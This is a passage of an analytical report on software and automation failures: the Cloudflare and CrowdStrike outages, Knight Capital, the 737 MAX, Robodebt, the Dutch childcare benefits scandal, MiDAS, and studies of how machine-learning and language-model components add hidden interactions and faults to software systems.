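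CrowdStrike and Microsoft gave no total for the financial loss. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The estimate leaves out smaller firms and the rest of the world, but even a loss ten times as large would be less than 1 per cent of Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion.

### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare carries and filters internet traffic for other companies' websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program), and customers can block visitors based on the score. The model needs a file listing the features, or traits of a request, to use in scoring. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it across its whole network because bot operators change tactics quickly.

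On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database to make access more secure. The query that built a model's feature file did not specify which database to read, since it had previously had access to only one. The change gave it access to a second set of the same columns, so it added duplicates to the file. The model normally used about 60 features, and Cloudflare's traffic software had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed because it could not handle the error. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages.

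The failure was unusually hard to diagnose (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were applying the permissions change gradually, which is normally a safeguard, but here it disguised the cause. Some queries ran on updated parts of the database and others did not, so every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, and it failed, recovered and failed again. The team suspected an attack, and this seemed more likely because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down too.

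Other Cloudflare services that depended on the traffic software also failed. Most customers could not log in to the control panel because the test that distinguishes people from bots at login was unavailable. The company's debugging tools used so much processing power to record the errors that they slowed the traffic still getting through. After the main repair, a backlog of logins and automatic retries overloaded the control panel until engineers added capacity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated this kind of retry load.

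At 13:05 UTC engineers reduced the damage by routing two services around the failing software. They stopped distributing new feature files at 14:24 and installed an earlier file across the network by 14:30, a little over three hours after the outage began. All systems were working normally at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019 but did not estimate what it cost customers.

Some customers were still using an older version of the traffic software, which gave every request a bot score of zero instead of crashing. Those who blocked suspected bots turned away legitimate visitors. This attracted less attention than the error pages, but it is closer to how a faulty model can cause harm, because the software kept running and produced wrong scores.

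### Speed, spread and recovery

| Case | Speed | Spread | Reversibility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes of trading | One firm, with price effects in at least 75 stocks | Knight could stop the orders but not recover its losses | More than $460 million |
| 737 MAX | Crashes 13 and 6 minutes after take-off, 132 days apart | Two aircraft, in a fleet sharing the same design | Boeing could correct the design; the deaths were permanent | 346 deaths, plus a rescue diver |
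| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes from release to withdrawal | About 8.5 million devices | About 99 per cent of machines back online within 11 days | $5.4 billion by one partial estimate |
| Cloudflare | New file across the network every five minutes | Most of the company's core traffic | Main service back in about three hours, the rest in under six | No published total |

The two accidents that affected the most machines killed nobody directly, as far as the companies' reports indicate, while two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The harm depended more on what the machines controlled than on how many failed. Even a temporary computer failure at a hospital may harm patients who need care before the system is restored.

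In all four accidents the failure stayed largely within a shared component: Knight's servers, Boeing's design, CrowdStrike's software and Cloudflare's network. The disruption affected outsiders, but there is no evidence that it made other brokers' routers or other aircraft designs fail in turn. A common-cause failure can affect every organisation that uses the shared component, but it spreads further only if it starts a cascade among organisations that do not use it.

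CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had reason to send files out quickly, since slow updates give attackers more time. Removing the tight coupling would therefore have weakened security. However, neither company had to let a malformed file crash the software that read it, and both have since strengthened their checks on such files.

### Which were system accidents

*Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, describes a Patriot battery's failure to intercept a missile that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, near the end of the Gulf War. The battery's software had gradually lost precision during long operation. The study does not classify the failure as a normal accident, despite the system's complexity and tight coupling, because specialists understood the cause and had already written a fix.

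Cloudflare's outage is the clearest system accident of the four. A reasonable change to permissions exposed an old assumption in a query. The query then produced a longer file, which hit a memory limit, and the gradual rollout of the change misled the people looking for the cause. Anyone examining one of these parts alone would have had little reason to expect the others to matter.

The 737 MAX crashes were mainly design and management failures. Several things did go wrong together on the Lion Air flight, but engineers know that sensors fail, and Boeing let its software repeatedly push the nose down based on a single sensor. The second crash fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident even less well, because by then Boeing and the FAA knew about the hazard.

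CrowdStrike's crash resulted from ordinary failures of testing and release, although the company's description of a "confluence" of issues sounds like a system accident. The company had tested the general type of content but not this particular file, which it then sent everywhere at once. Loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer before release would very probably have exposed the fault.

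Knight is harder to classify, but it probably began as a system accident and became ruinous through poor management. A reused flag, a displaced counter and a missed server combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and the staff made the accident worse when they tried to fix it. The SEC thought that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented it. It could still be a system accident, since the operators at Three Mile Island could also have handled any one of their four failures alone. But Knight's loss grew so large because the firm had no automatic limit that could block the orders.

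A stricter reader might classify Cloudflare's outage as an ordinary failure too, because failing to handle an oversized file is a familiar programming mistake. Hopkins's complaint about vague definitions applies here. Under either classification, the practical remedy is for the software to reject bad files.

### Relevance to AI

Only Cloudflare's accident involved a machine-learning model, and what the model had learned did not cause it. Power Peg and MCAS followed fixed rules. CrowdStrike says the faulty content was separate from its AI models. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but its technical account supports the claim.

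The four cases are therefore good evidence about the systems people use to deploy AI. A bank that receives model updates automatically could install a harmful one as quickly as CrowdStrike's customers did, and its staff could ignore warnings as Knight's did. *Machine Failing* makes a similar argument about military AI, which people will also develop, buy and operate as software. The cases do not show how often learned models make mistakes or how well users notice them.

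These cases may also make AI accidents look easier to diagnose than they are. CrowdStrike could identify the missing input and Cloudflare could find the query, but a learned model may have no single faulty line to correct. Its failures may also be less visible than a blue screen or a sudden dive. A credit model that wrongly refuses one good applicant in fifty can run for months while server monitoring shows no fault. The 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, is more relevant to learned models because it involved a perception system.

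### How fame distorts the sample

These accidents became well known because they were large enough to attract investigators. A collection of famous cases will therefore exaggerate the harm from a typical failure and miss many failures that stopped early. In October 2011, for example, Knight mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million, about a sixtieth of its later loss. It responded by changing the system concerned but did not review its controls more broadly. The SEC described this episode because it was investigating the larger accident.

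If mechanics had replaced the faulty sensor the night before the Lion Air crash, the aircraft's previous flight might have remained an entry in a maintenance log, and the weakness in MCAS would still have been present across the fleet. Anyone counting only crashes would have thought the design was safe until the first one.

Focusing on famous failures also distorts the search for causes. Perrow warned against blaming an accident on whatever conditions preceded it. His warning applies to the unread e-mails at Knight, because nobody knows how many other brokers ignored similar messages without losing money.

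The sample also favours visible failures that somebody had a reason to publish. Regulators can compel a broker to hand over its records, and a company whose outage blocks millions of visitors has to explain it. A supplier whose model quietly gives bad advice to a few hundred businesses faces no such pressure and can settle complaints privately.

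## Public inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule to demand repayment of welfare benefits, including from many people who owed nothing. In the Netherlands, the tax authority reclaimed childcare allowances from tens of thousands of parents, and a learned model helped it choose whom to check. Both schemes sent out wrong decisions one letter at a time for years, and staff could have stopped either on any working day.

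Most of what is known about Robodebt comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a web page from the day the inquiry reported, reproduces much of its overview. The scheme began with pilots in 2015 and went online nationally in September 2016. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts in this way.

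### How averaging created false debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that someone who loses a job gets help straight away, however much they earned earlier in the year. But the tax office gave the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, only one total from each employer for a period that could be as long as a financial year. If that total did not match what the recipient had reported, and the recipient did not explain the difference, the department's system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period.

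Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13. She reports her income correctly. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. Robodebt divides that by 26 and treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she was out of work.

A simplified benefit might pay A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. If she is wrongly treated as earning A$500 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$2,600. The scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises the supposed debt to A$2,860, although she owes nothing. The same calculation would have entitled her to A$300 in each fortnight when she was working, but she claimed nothing then, so nothing is deducted from the debt.

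Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked for this woman if her employer had given the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to specify the financial year. Averaging was especially likely to give wrong results for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as an expert who wrote a report for the inquiry explains on Austaxpolicy.

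### Silence as proof of debt

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch was only a reason to look at a file. Each year, compliance officers picked about 20,000 files in which an overpayment seemed most likely, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to work through 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little staff time as possible, and the government later added five more years.

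The recipient now had to disprove the debt. Some demands concerned earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online.

People who did not answer the department's letter got a debt calculated by averaging their annual income. Many never saw the letter because they had moved and the department sent it to their old address. Others logged on and confirmed that their annual income was correct, as the letter asked, without any warning that the system would then average it. By January 27, 2017, 99,404 people had averaged debts, 76 per cent of everyone who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not find the mistake.

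### Five years of warnings

Officials had evidence of the problem before the scheme started. The table draws on the inquiry's overview and the *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023).

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaged debts might not comply with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and promised no change in how the department assessed income |
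| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from debts calculated by hand | Work on the proposal sped up |
| 2015 | About 60 per cent of people in a pilot did not respond | A draft brief for the head of the department never went to her |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reported false debts and a young man's suicide; welfare groups complained | Ministers defended the scheme; the department suspended averaging for some cases, then resumed it in August |
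| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said the law did not permit averaging of this kind | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone in November |

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal also gave warnings. Several of its members cancelled debts because an average does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight. If Human Services disagreed, it should have referred the decisions to Social Services, which could have appealed and obtained a ruling that applied to everyone. Human Services instead gathered better evidence in those cases and kept averaging in all the others. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not use them.

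The department tried the same approach in 2019, when a recipient named Masterton took it to the Federal Court. It recalculated her debt as zero and hoped the case would end there. A second recipient, Amato, obtained a settlement with a formal declaration that averaged tax data could not establish a debt.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in early 2017. Social Services first showed him a new in-house opinion in favour of averaging. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and told him, falsely, that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with it. His April 2017 report found that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available, and ministers cited it against critics for more than two years. The Ombudsman's outside review had made the scheme harder to stop, because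 it relied on information from the departments he was reviewing.

### Refunds and findings of misconduct

In 2020 the government decided to cancel debts calculated by income averaging and refund what people had already paid. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Estimates of the number of people affected vary slightly, and Jones's *Fearful and forceless* gives 433,000 people and A$1.73 billion, an average of about A$4,000 each.

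After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the recipients reopened their class action. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million. The settlement still needed court approval when it was announced, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion, including refunded and cancelled debts. The policy package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

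The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that Holmes identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices and was confident that there had been other similar tragedies.

Several bodies have since examined individuals' conduct. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two heads of Human Services, had broken the public service code 97 times between them (The Conversation, *Two former federal departmental heads breached public service code 25 times*). The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to it. On March 11, 2026, it reported that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and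 that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial (NACC, *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*).

The NACC found that the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Holmes had concluded that Morrison, as social services minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question about the legal advice. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) says that the NACC investigation clears him of misleading Cabinet.

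### The Dutch rule of all or nothing

Dutch parents receive childcare allowance in advance, and the tax authority settles the exact amount afterwards. Parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the authority demanded the entire allowance back from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents pay €1,900 of the €2,000 they owe. A proportionate settlement would recognise €11,900 of costs and reduce the allowance by about €83. Under the all-or-nothing practice, a family in this position had to repay all €10,000. A missing signature or receipt could have the same result. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which shut them out of the ordinary repayment plans.

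A parliamentary committee chaired by Chris van Dam found in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the Dutch state had violated basic principles of the rule of law in the childcare benefits scandal. It blamed parliament for passing a law that made too little allowance for hardship, ministers and the tax authority for enforcing it harshly, and the administrative courts for upholding the practice. The highest of those courts did not reverse its position until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could recover a proportionate amount. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry examined fraud policy across the benefits system and warned in *Blind to People and the Law* (2024) that something similar could happen again.

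### What the risk model did

From 2013 the authority also used a risk-classification model, which was trained on earlier applications and gave each new one a score. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) criticises the model as a black box, because the official who received a file was not told why the score was high.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the model used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator, and found this unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had also kept records of applicants' second nationalities that it no longer needed, covering about 1.4 million people in 2018, and had used nationality when searching for organised fraud. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Amnesty regards the use of nationality as racial profiling.

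The model influenced who had to prove their entitlement, but not the penalty for failing to do so. If the law had required proportionate recovery, the family in the example would have received a demand for €83, however high its score. Without the model, some other way of choosing files would have exposed other families to demands for €10,000.

The order of events supports this separation. The state is compensating parents for decisions going back to 2005, eight years before the model was introduced. In one of the best-known episodes, staff suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and in 2014 stopped the allowances of hundreds of its customers as a group, a step that required no risk score. Nobody has established how many victims came to the authority's attention through the model, so the model's share of the total harm is unknown. Discriminating when choosing whom to check was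 wrong in itself, even where the parents turned out to owe nothing.

About 69,000 parents had applied for compensation when applications closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had accepted more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each accepted parent receives at least €30,000 and can claim for further losses. Many had lost homes, jobs or relationships while in debt. Compensation has been slow because officials have to reconstruct old files and assess each family's losses separately. In 2025, the government planned for the work to continue into 2027.

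Children's services had also removed about 2,000 children of affected parents from their homes. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared the affected families with similar ones and did not find that the affair had made such measures more likely. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how many removals the tax authority caused.

### The same averaging error in Michigan

The US state of Michigan made Robodebt's mistake earlier and over a shorter period. Its Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year, so someone who had worked for a few weeks and then claimed benefit appeared to have hidden income. MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and treated a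 failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS issued many findings of fraud without any human decision. When the state reviewed 22,427 of these findings, it reversed about 93 per cent. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action. This is good evidence that a design like Robodebt's could arise outside one Australian department, since averaging income and presuming against people who do not answer are both obvious ways to save staff time.

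### Why the harm lasted so long

A process that runs for years gives people time to intervene, but that time is slack only if someone learns about the failure and has both the authority and a reason to act. In these cases that took years, for several reasons.

The victims were scattered, and many were ashamed. A server crash disrupts all its users at once, but a family with a letter from the tax office has no way of knowing about other families with similar letters. The Dutch affair came to light partly because the customers of the Eindhoven childminding agency had all lost their allowances together, and Eva González Pérez, a lawyer with links to the agency, could see that they were in the same position. Had the authority picked the same number of parents from all over the country, each might have hired a different lawyer or none.

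Each error also looked plausible on its own. Reporting earnings every fortnight is difficult, so a recipient who got a demand for A$2,600 might well have believed that she had made a mistake in 2012. An official looking at her file would have seen a real mismatch between two sets of government records. The pattern was visible only to someone who compared many averaged debts with correct ones, as Human Services had done in 2014.

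The scheme's routine figures would not have raised an alarm, because a false debt that nobody contested counted as a success. The department reported that about 80 per cent of the first letters sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the remainder a 20 per cent error rate, but the 80 per cent could also have included false debts, because the system raised debts against people who did not reply. If people ignored these letters as often as they had in the pilot, up to 60 of those 80 percentage points could have come from people who never answered.

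When Human Services recalculated a debt after a tribunal decision, the person affected got justice, but a chance to test the rule was lost. This is why Amato's case stopped the scheme and Masterton's did not. An appeals system that quietly settles every strong case can look responsive for years while the rule keeps producing new mistakes.

Finally, officials had reasons not to look for problems. The budget already included the promised savings, which depended on averaging. Staff who had worked on the early versions described a fear of bringing bad news. Holmes concluded that Wilson had refrained from enquiring too closely into how the scheme could work without averaging, because the minister wanted it to proceed. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised the problem with her supervisor and her director in 2016 and e-mailed the head of the department in January 2017, with no effect. In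 the Netherlands, an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised in March 2017 that the tax authority had wronged the parents in Eindhoven and should compensate them, but her memo did not reach parliament until 2020.

In Australia, this delay did measurable harm. Robodebt's flaws were public by January 2017, when the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people. The final number was above 400,000, so most victims probably received their debts after the government had good reason to stop the scheme.

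### Accidents or policy wrongs

Robodebt fits normal accident theory poorly because Perrow's system accidents come from interactions nobody foresaw, while lawyers had foreseen the problem with income averaging before the first letter went out. Some of the scheme's interactions were unplanned. An old address, a rule that treated silence as agreement and imprecise dates from an employer could together create a debt that none would have caused alone. Software faults also sometimes duplicated an employer or deleted income that a recipient had declared. But averaging produced false debts even when the software worked correctly.

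The scheme was also loosely coupled. Weeks passed between a letter and a debt, officials could withdraw a debt at any time, and one person's false debt did not cause another's. In the branching model, R was close to zero and the harm came from the number of starting points, as in the CrowdStrike outage. The failure would not have stopped on its own, because every new financial year produced more mismatches.

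A system can impose very tight coupling on benefit recipients even when the government has ample slack. The government could wait months for its money, but if it deducted repayments from a current benefit or seized a tax refund, a household with no savings might miss the rent within days. Some of the damage then spreads, from an unpaid debt to a lost home and then a lost job, and the department cannot see this happening.

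Leveson's idea of accidents as failures of control describes these cases better than Perrow's idea of normal accidents. In Australia, the department removed feedback it needed by discouraging telephone calls and treating a failure to reply as an answer. But Leveson's account is incomplete, because plenty of feedback did arrive, and senior people withheld it from others or disregarded it.

These cases can therefore reasonably be called policy wrongs rather than accidents. Kroll and his co-authors warn against calling a disaster unforeseeable when managers had been told about the hazard, and the 2026 findings of intentional deception support that view for Robodebt. So does the manual version of the scheme. In 2015 and 2016 staff were already raising averaged debts by hand against people who did not respond, so the government did not need an automated system to commit the wrong. The Dutch practice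 of full recovery likewise followed the law as the courts then understood it.

The objection is weaker for the first stage of Robodebt. Two officials who developed the idea misread a section of the welfare law as permitting averaging, and Holmes found no evidence that they knew then that the method was unlawful. A simple mistake like this, built into a system that nobody had tested properly, is an accident in the everyday sense. It became a policy wrong as people who knew better let it continue, which they had begun to do by early 2015 and had no excuse for by early 2017. MiDAS may be closer to an accident, since the state ended fully automatic findings within two years, although its designers also chose to treat people who did not respond as guilty.

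Automation allowed Robodebt's bad rule to reach far more people. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files in a year, while the online system sent 20,000 notices in a week. It also removed the officers who would have phoned employers and found out when a job had ended. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry as saying that the coded rules would stay in place until a person changed them. If the department had needed thousands of extra officers to apply the rule, it would have faced the cost, and probably the objections, much sooner.

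The harm was serious, but A$2.4 billion (about US$1.6 billion) is less than one six-thousandth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe, and the known deaths in Australia are far fewer than those in the 737 MAX crashes. The harm from slow failures like these grows with the number of people a single authority can reach and the years it takes to stop them. That took about two years in Michigan, more than four in Australia and over a decade in the Netherlands, all rich places with courts, a free press and opposition politicians.

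Holmes's recommendations deal mostly with detection. She proposed that the tribunal's successor publish its first-level decisions on social security, that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that a public body audit automated decisions. Publishing tribunal decisions would probably have helped most, since a recipient's lawyer could then have quickly found the earlier rulings against averaging. An auditor is a less certain remedy, because the Ombudsman already had the job of examining the scheme and two departments acted to deceive his office. Holmes therefore also recommended a legal duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman and a stronger power for him to obtain documents.

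## Studies of how learned components change software systems

Robodebt's rule was simple arithmetic, and anyone who saw it could work out whom it would wrong. A neural network has no such rule to read. Its developers adjust millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples, and they can learn little from the weights about how the network will respond to an unfamiliar input. This opacity alone does not make a system interactively complex. Some evidence suggests that learned components cause more unplanned interactions than ordinary code does, but it is incomplete.

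### Entanglement and undeclared consumers

Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), based on their experience at Google, that learned components erode the boundaries that keep software manageable. An engineer can usually rewrite one module without disturbing the rest of the program, as long as its inputs and outputs keep the agreed form. But a learned model mixes its inputs together, so changing one can alter how the model uses all the others. They call this entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

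When components are entangled, improving one can make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on whether a payment is fraudulent. Each is wrong on 10 payments in every 100, but no two are wrong on the same payment, so the majority is always right. Engineers then improve one model so that it is wrong on only 8 payments in 100, but a second model is also wrong on those 8, so the majority is now wrong on them too.

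An undeclared consumer is a program that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. For example, a fraud team might save its model's scores to a log, and a marketing team might start using the log to decide who gets a loan offer. When the fraud team adjusts its scores, the offers change too, and neither team knows why. The two teams' systems are tightly coupled, but no diagram of the system shows the link.

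Models can also influence each other through the outside world, in what Sculley and colleagues call hidden feedback loops. One model might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. A change to either affects what visitors click on, and the other model then learns from those clicks. The paper also describes two investment firms whose price-prediction models are connected only through the market. A bug in one firm's model could change the other firm's trades.

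The paper describes these problems from practice but does not measure how common they are. It acknowledges that conventional software also has undeclared consumers, a problem known as "visibility debt", but claims that data dependencies are harder to find. A compiler can list every part of a program that calls a given function, but in 2015 few tools could list every model that relied on a given column of data.

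### Models that test alike and behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provide firmer evidence of hidden influences. They trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training.

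The 50 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones. The researchers attribute this to underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training data and pass the test equally well, and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

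They found the same problem in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The accuracy of ten versions, again differing only in the seed, varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A third experiment, on skin conditions, was less conclusive. Accuracy varied between models for some skin types, but for most of these types chance could explain the variation.

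Compiling the same program twice normally produces copies that behave the same way, but retraining a network with a different random seed may change how well the product works with a camera that a hospital buys years later. Nobody thinks of the seed as a design decision, and its effect on performance with the new camera is an unplanned and hidden interaction in Perrow's sense.

The seed still mattered much less than the pixelation, which cut average accuracy by 56 points. A hospital would therefore gain more from testing its model on the new camera than from worrying about the seed. The classifiers are also old. A stronger model, first trained on a much larger collection of images, kept an average accuracy of 55.5 per cent on the pixelated ones. Its scores still differed between seeds, however, and varied about 20 times as much on low-contrast images as on ordinary ones.

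### Updates that break what worked

The same experiment indicates what could happen when a company replaces a model with a retrained one. Pairs of the 50 classifiers gave different answers for 16 per cent of ordinary test images. Because the models are equally accurate, switching from one to another must correct about as many answers as it spoils, so at most half of these differences can be new mistakes. Up to 8 images in 100 could therefore go from right to wrong while the reported accuracy stays at 75.9 per cent, and a program that depends on those answers would start to fail after the update.

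Sculley and colleagues consider how correcting a badly calibrated input can do harm when a model has learned to compensate for the error. Suppose a supplier's fraud score is always 10 points too high, and a bank's model has learned from past cases to block payments that score above 80. When the supplier fixes the error, payments that used to score 85 now score 75, and the bank lets them through, even though neither company has introduced a fault.

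A hand-written rule to block scores above 80 would fail in the same way, but an engineer could search the code for the number 80, whereas a learned model spreads its adjustment over many weights. The bank could protect itself by keeping a frozen copy of the old score until it has tested the new one. This adds some slack, but the bank would have to maintain two versions and rely for a while on an outdated one.

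Updates are harder still when models are built to correct other models. If a lender builds a second model that adjusts the first for a different country, and a third that adjusts the second for small businesses, improving the first may make the other two less accurate. Sculley and his co-authors warn of a deadlock in which improving any single model makes the whole system worse. They do not report how often this happens. The figure of 8 images in 100 is an upper limit for one family of classifiers, not a rate of failed updates in real products.

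### Data problems that surface years later

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and landslide monitoring. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The researchers found that 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with data causes compounding harm at later stages, and 45.3 per cent had experienced two or more.

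The most common type of cascade, which 54.7 per cent reported, occurred when a model trained on clean data was used in the physical world. One eye-disease model, trained on images free of noise, missed the disease when there were small specks of dust on the image. A team in India found that a slight camera movement could make its model for detecting traffic violations fail. These cascades took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use.

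These delays fit the idea of interactive complexity well, because a person cleaning a lens or mounting a camera has no reason to think of a training set assembled years earlier. The 92 per cent figure is less informative than it looks, because the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, relied on self-reports, and counted consequences ranging from wasted effort to harm to patients. They also concluded that the cascades were often avoidable, which makes many of them look more like ordinary neglect than system accidents. Developers of conventional software might report a similar number of problems, but the researchers did not ask them the same questions.

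### Faults in software built on language models

The interviews date from 2020, before most companies could build a product by sending text to someone else's language model. In such products, the instructions to the model, called the prompt, serve some of the functions of program code. In *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, Tian, Wang and Yang (2025) surveyed the ways prompts fail and sorted them into six categories, from unclear intent to poor maintainability. They warn that small mistakes in a prompt can cascade into unreliable or insecure behaviour.

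*LIDL* (2026) proposes a method for locating faults in programs that use language models. It argues that traditional defects come from the code itself, whereas defects in these programs often arise where the code and the model interact. For instance, the model may return its answer in a format the program cannot read, or the program may send more text than the model can take.

Suppose an invoicing program reads an amount from a model's reply, and the reply has been a bare number thousands of times. Then a customer's letter mentions two currencies, and the model replies with a sentence explaining both amounts. The program reads the first figure and bills the customer for it. The model's answer was reasonable and the code did what its author intended, as in the accidents Leveson describes.

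Mismatched interfaces also occur in software without language models, as when CrowdStrike's software supplied 20 inputs but a file called for 21. A programmer can count a function's inputs before release, but the form of a model's reply may depend on the wording of a letter that nobody has written yet. Requiring the model to answer in a fixed format removes much of this uncertainty, though a correctly formatted reply can still contain the wrong number.

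Researchers haven't settled on how to classify these faults. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) lists risky ways of calling a language model from a program and compares them with two earlier catalogues. Its list overlaps with them on a few problems, such as incompatible output formats, but its other entries have no direct counterpart in either. The categories differ too much for anyone to combine the counts from several studies into a reliable rate.

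Some of the recent work also extends beyond non-agentic systems. *When Agents Fail* (2026) examines bugs in agents, and *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) covers software built on a standard for connecting models to tools, which both agents and fixed pipelines can use.

Public bug reports, like accident investigations, are also biased toward visible failures. *LIDL* takes its example cases from problems reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a customer paid a plausible but wrong invoice without questioning it, the case would never appear there.

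### Fewer stages and fewer checks

A learned component can also make a system simpler. According to Bianchi and colleagues, early machine translation needed separate stages to label parts of speech, replace words and work out their endings. One neural network now does all of this. A system with six hand-built stages has 15 pairs of stages that might affect each other unexpectedly, and replacing those stages with a single network removes the interfaces between them that could go wrong.

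Learned components can also cope with irregular input that would stop a conventional program. A healthcare practitioner told Sambasivan and colleagues that poorer data had sometimes made his team's model robust enough to ignore a bad image. The 50 classifiers in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment still identified 60.7 per cent of images after the most severe change in brightness. By contrast, Cloudflare's traffic software crashed because a file was too long.

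Conventional software also interacts in unforeseen ways. Sculley and his co-authors cite Knight Capital's revived code as a warning, although it involved no machine learning. They also estimate that at most 5 per cent of the code in a mature machine-learning system might do the learning, while the rest moves data in and out. If so, many of the unplanned interactions in an AI product probably take place in ordinary code, though much of that code exists only to support the model.

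End-to-end networks are simpler, but the stages they replaced also caught errors. Bianchi and his co-authors point out that each stage of a translation system needed its own sanity checks, which could flag a problem before it reached the next stage. A dictionary stage, for example, could report a word it did not recognise. An end-to-end network will usually produce a fluent sentence even when the translation is wrong. In 2017 Facebook's translation software rendered a man's "Good morning" as "Attack them", and police arrested him. A system built in stages might have made the same mistake, but there would have been more places to check for it.

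*Unsafe at any AUC* makes a related objection to treating a large model as one component. The model still contains many inputs, parts and human decisions, which now interact where engineers cannot inspect them. This is a persuasive argument that failures are harder to diagnose, but it does not show that a single network makes more errors than six stages would. Companies replaced the stages largely because the networks translated better.

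Tolerance of noise has a similar drawback. The 50 classifiers returned a label for every pixelated image, and about four in five of those labels were wrong. A crash would at least have kept the wrong labels from reaching the next program. Whether tolerance improves safety depends on whether the component can also recognise inputs it should refuse.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

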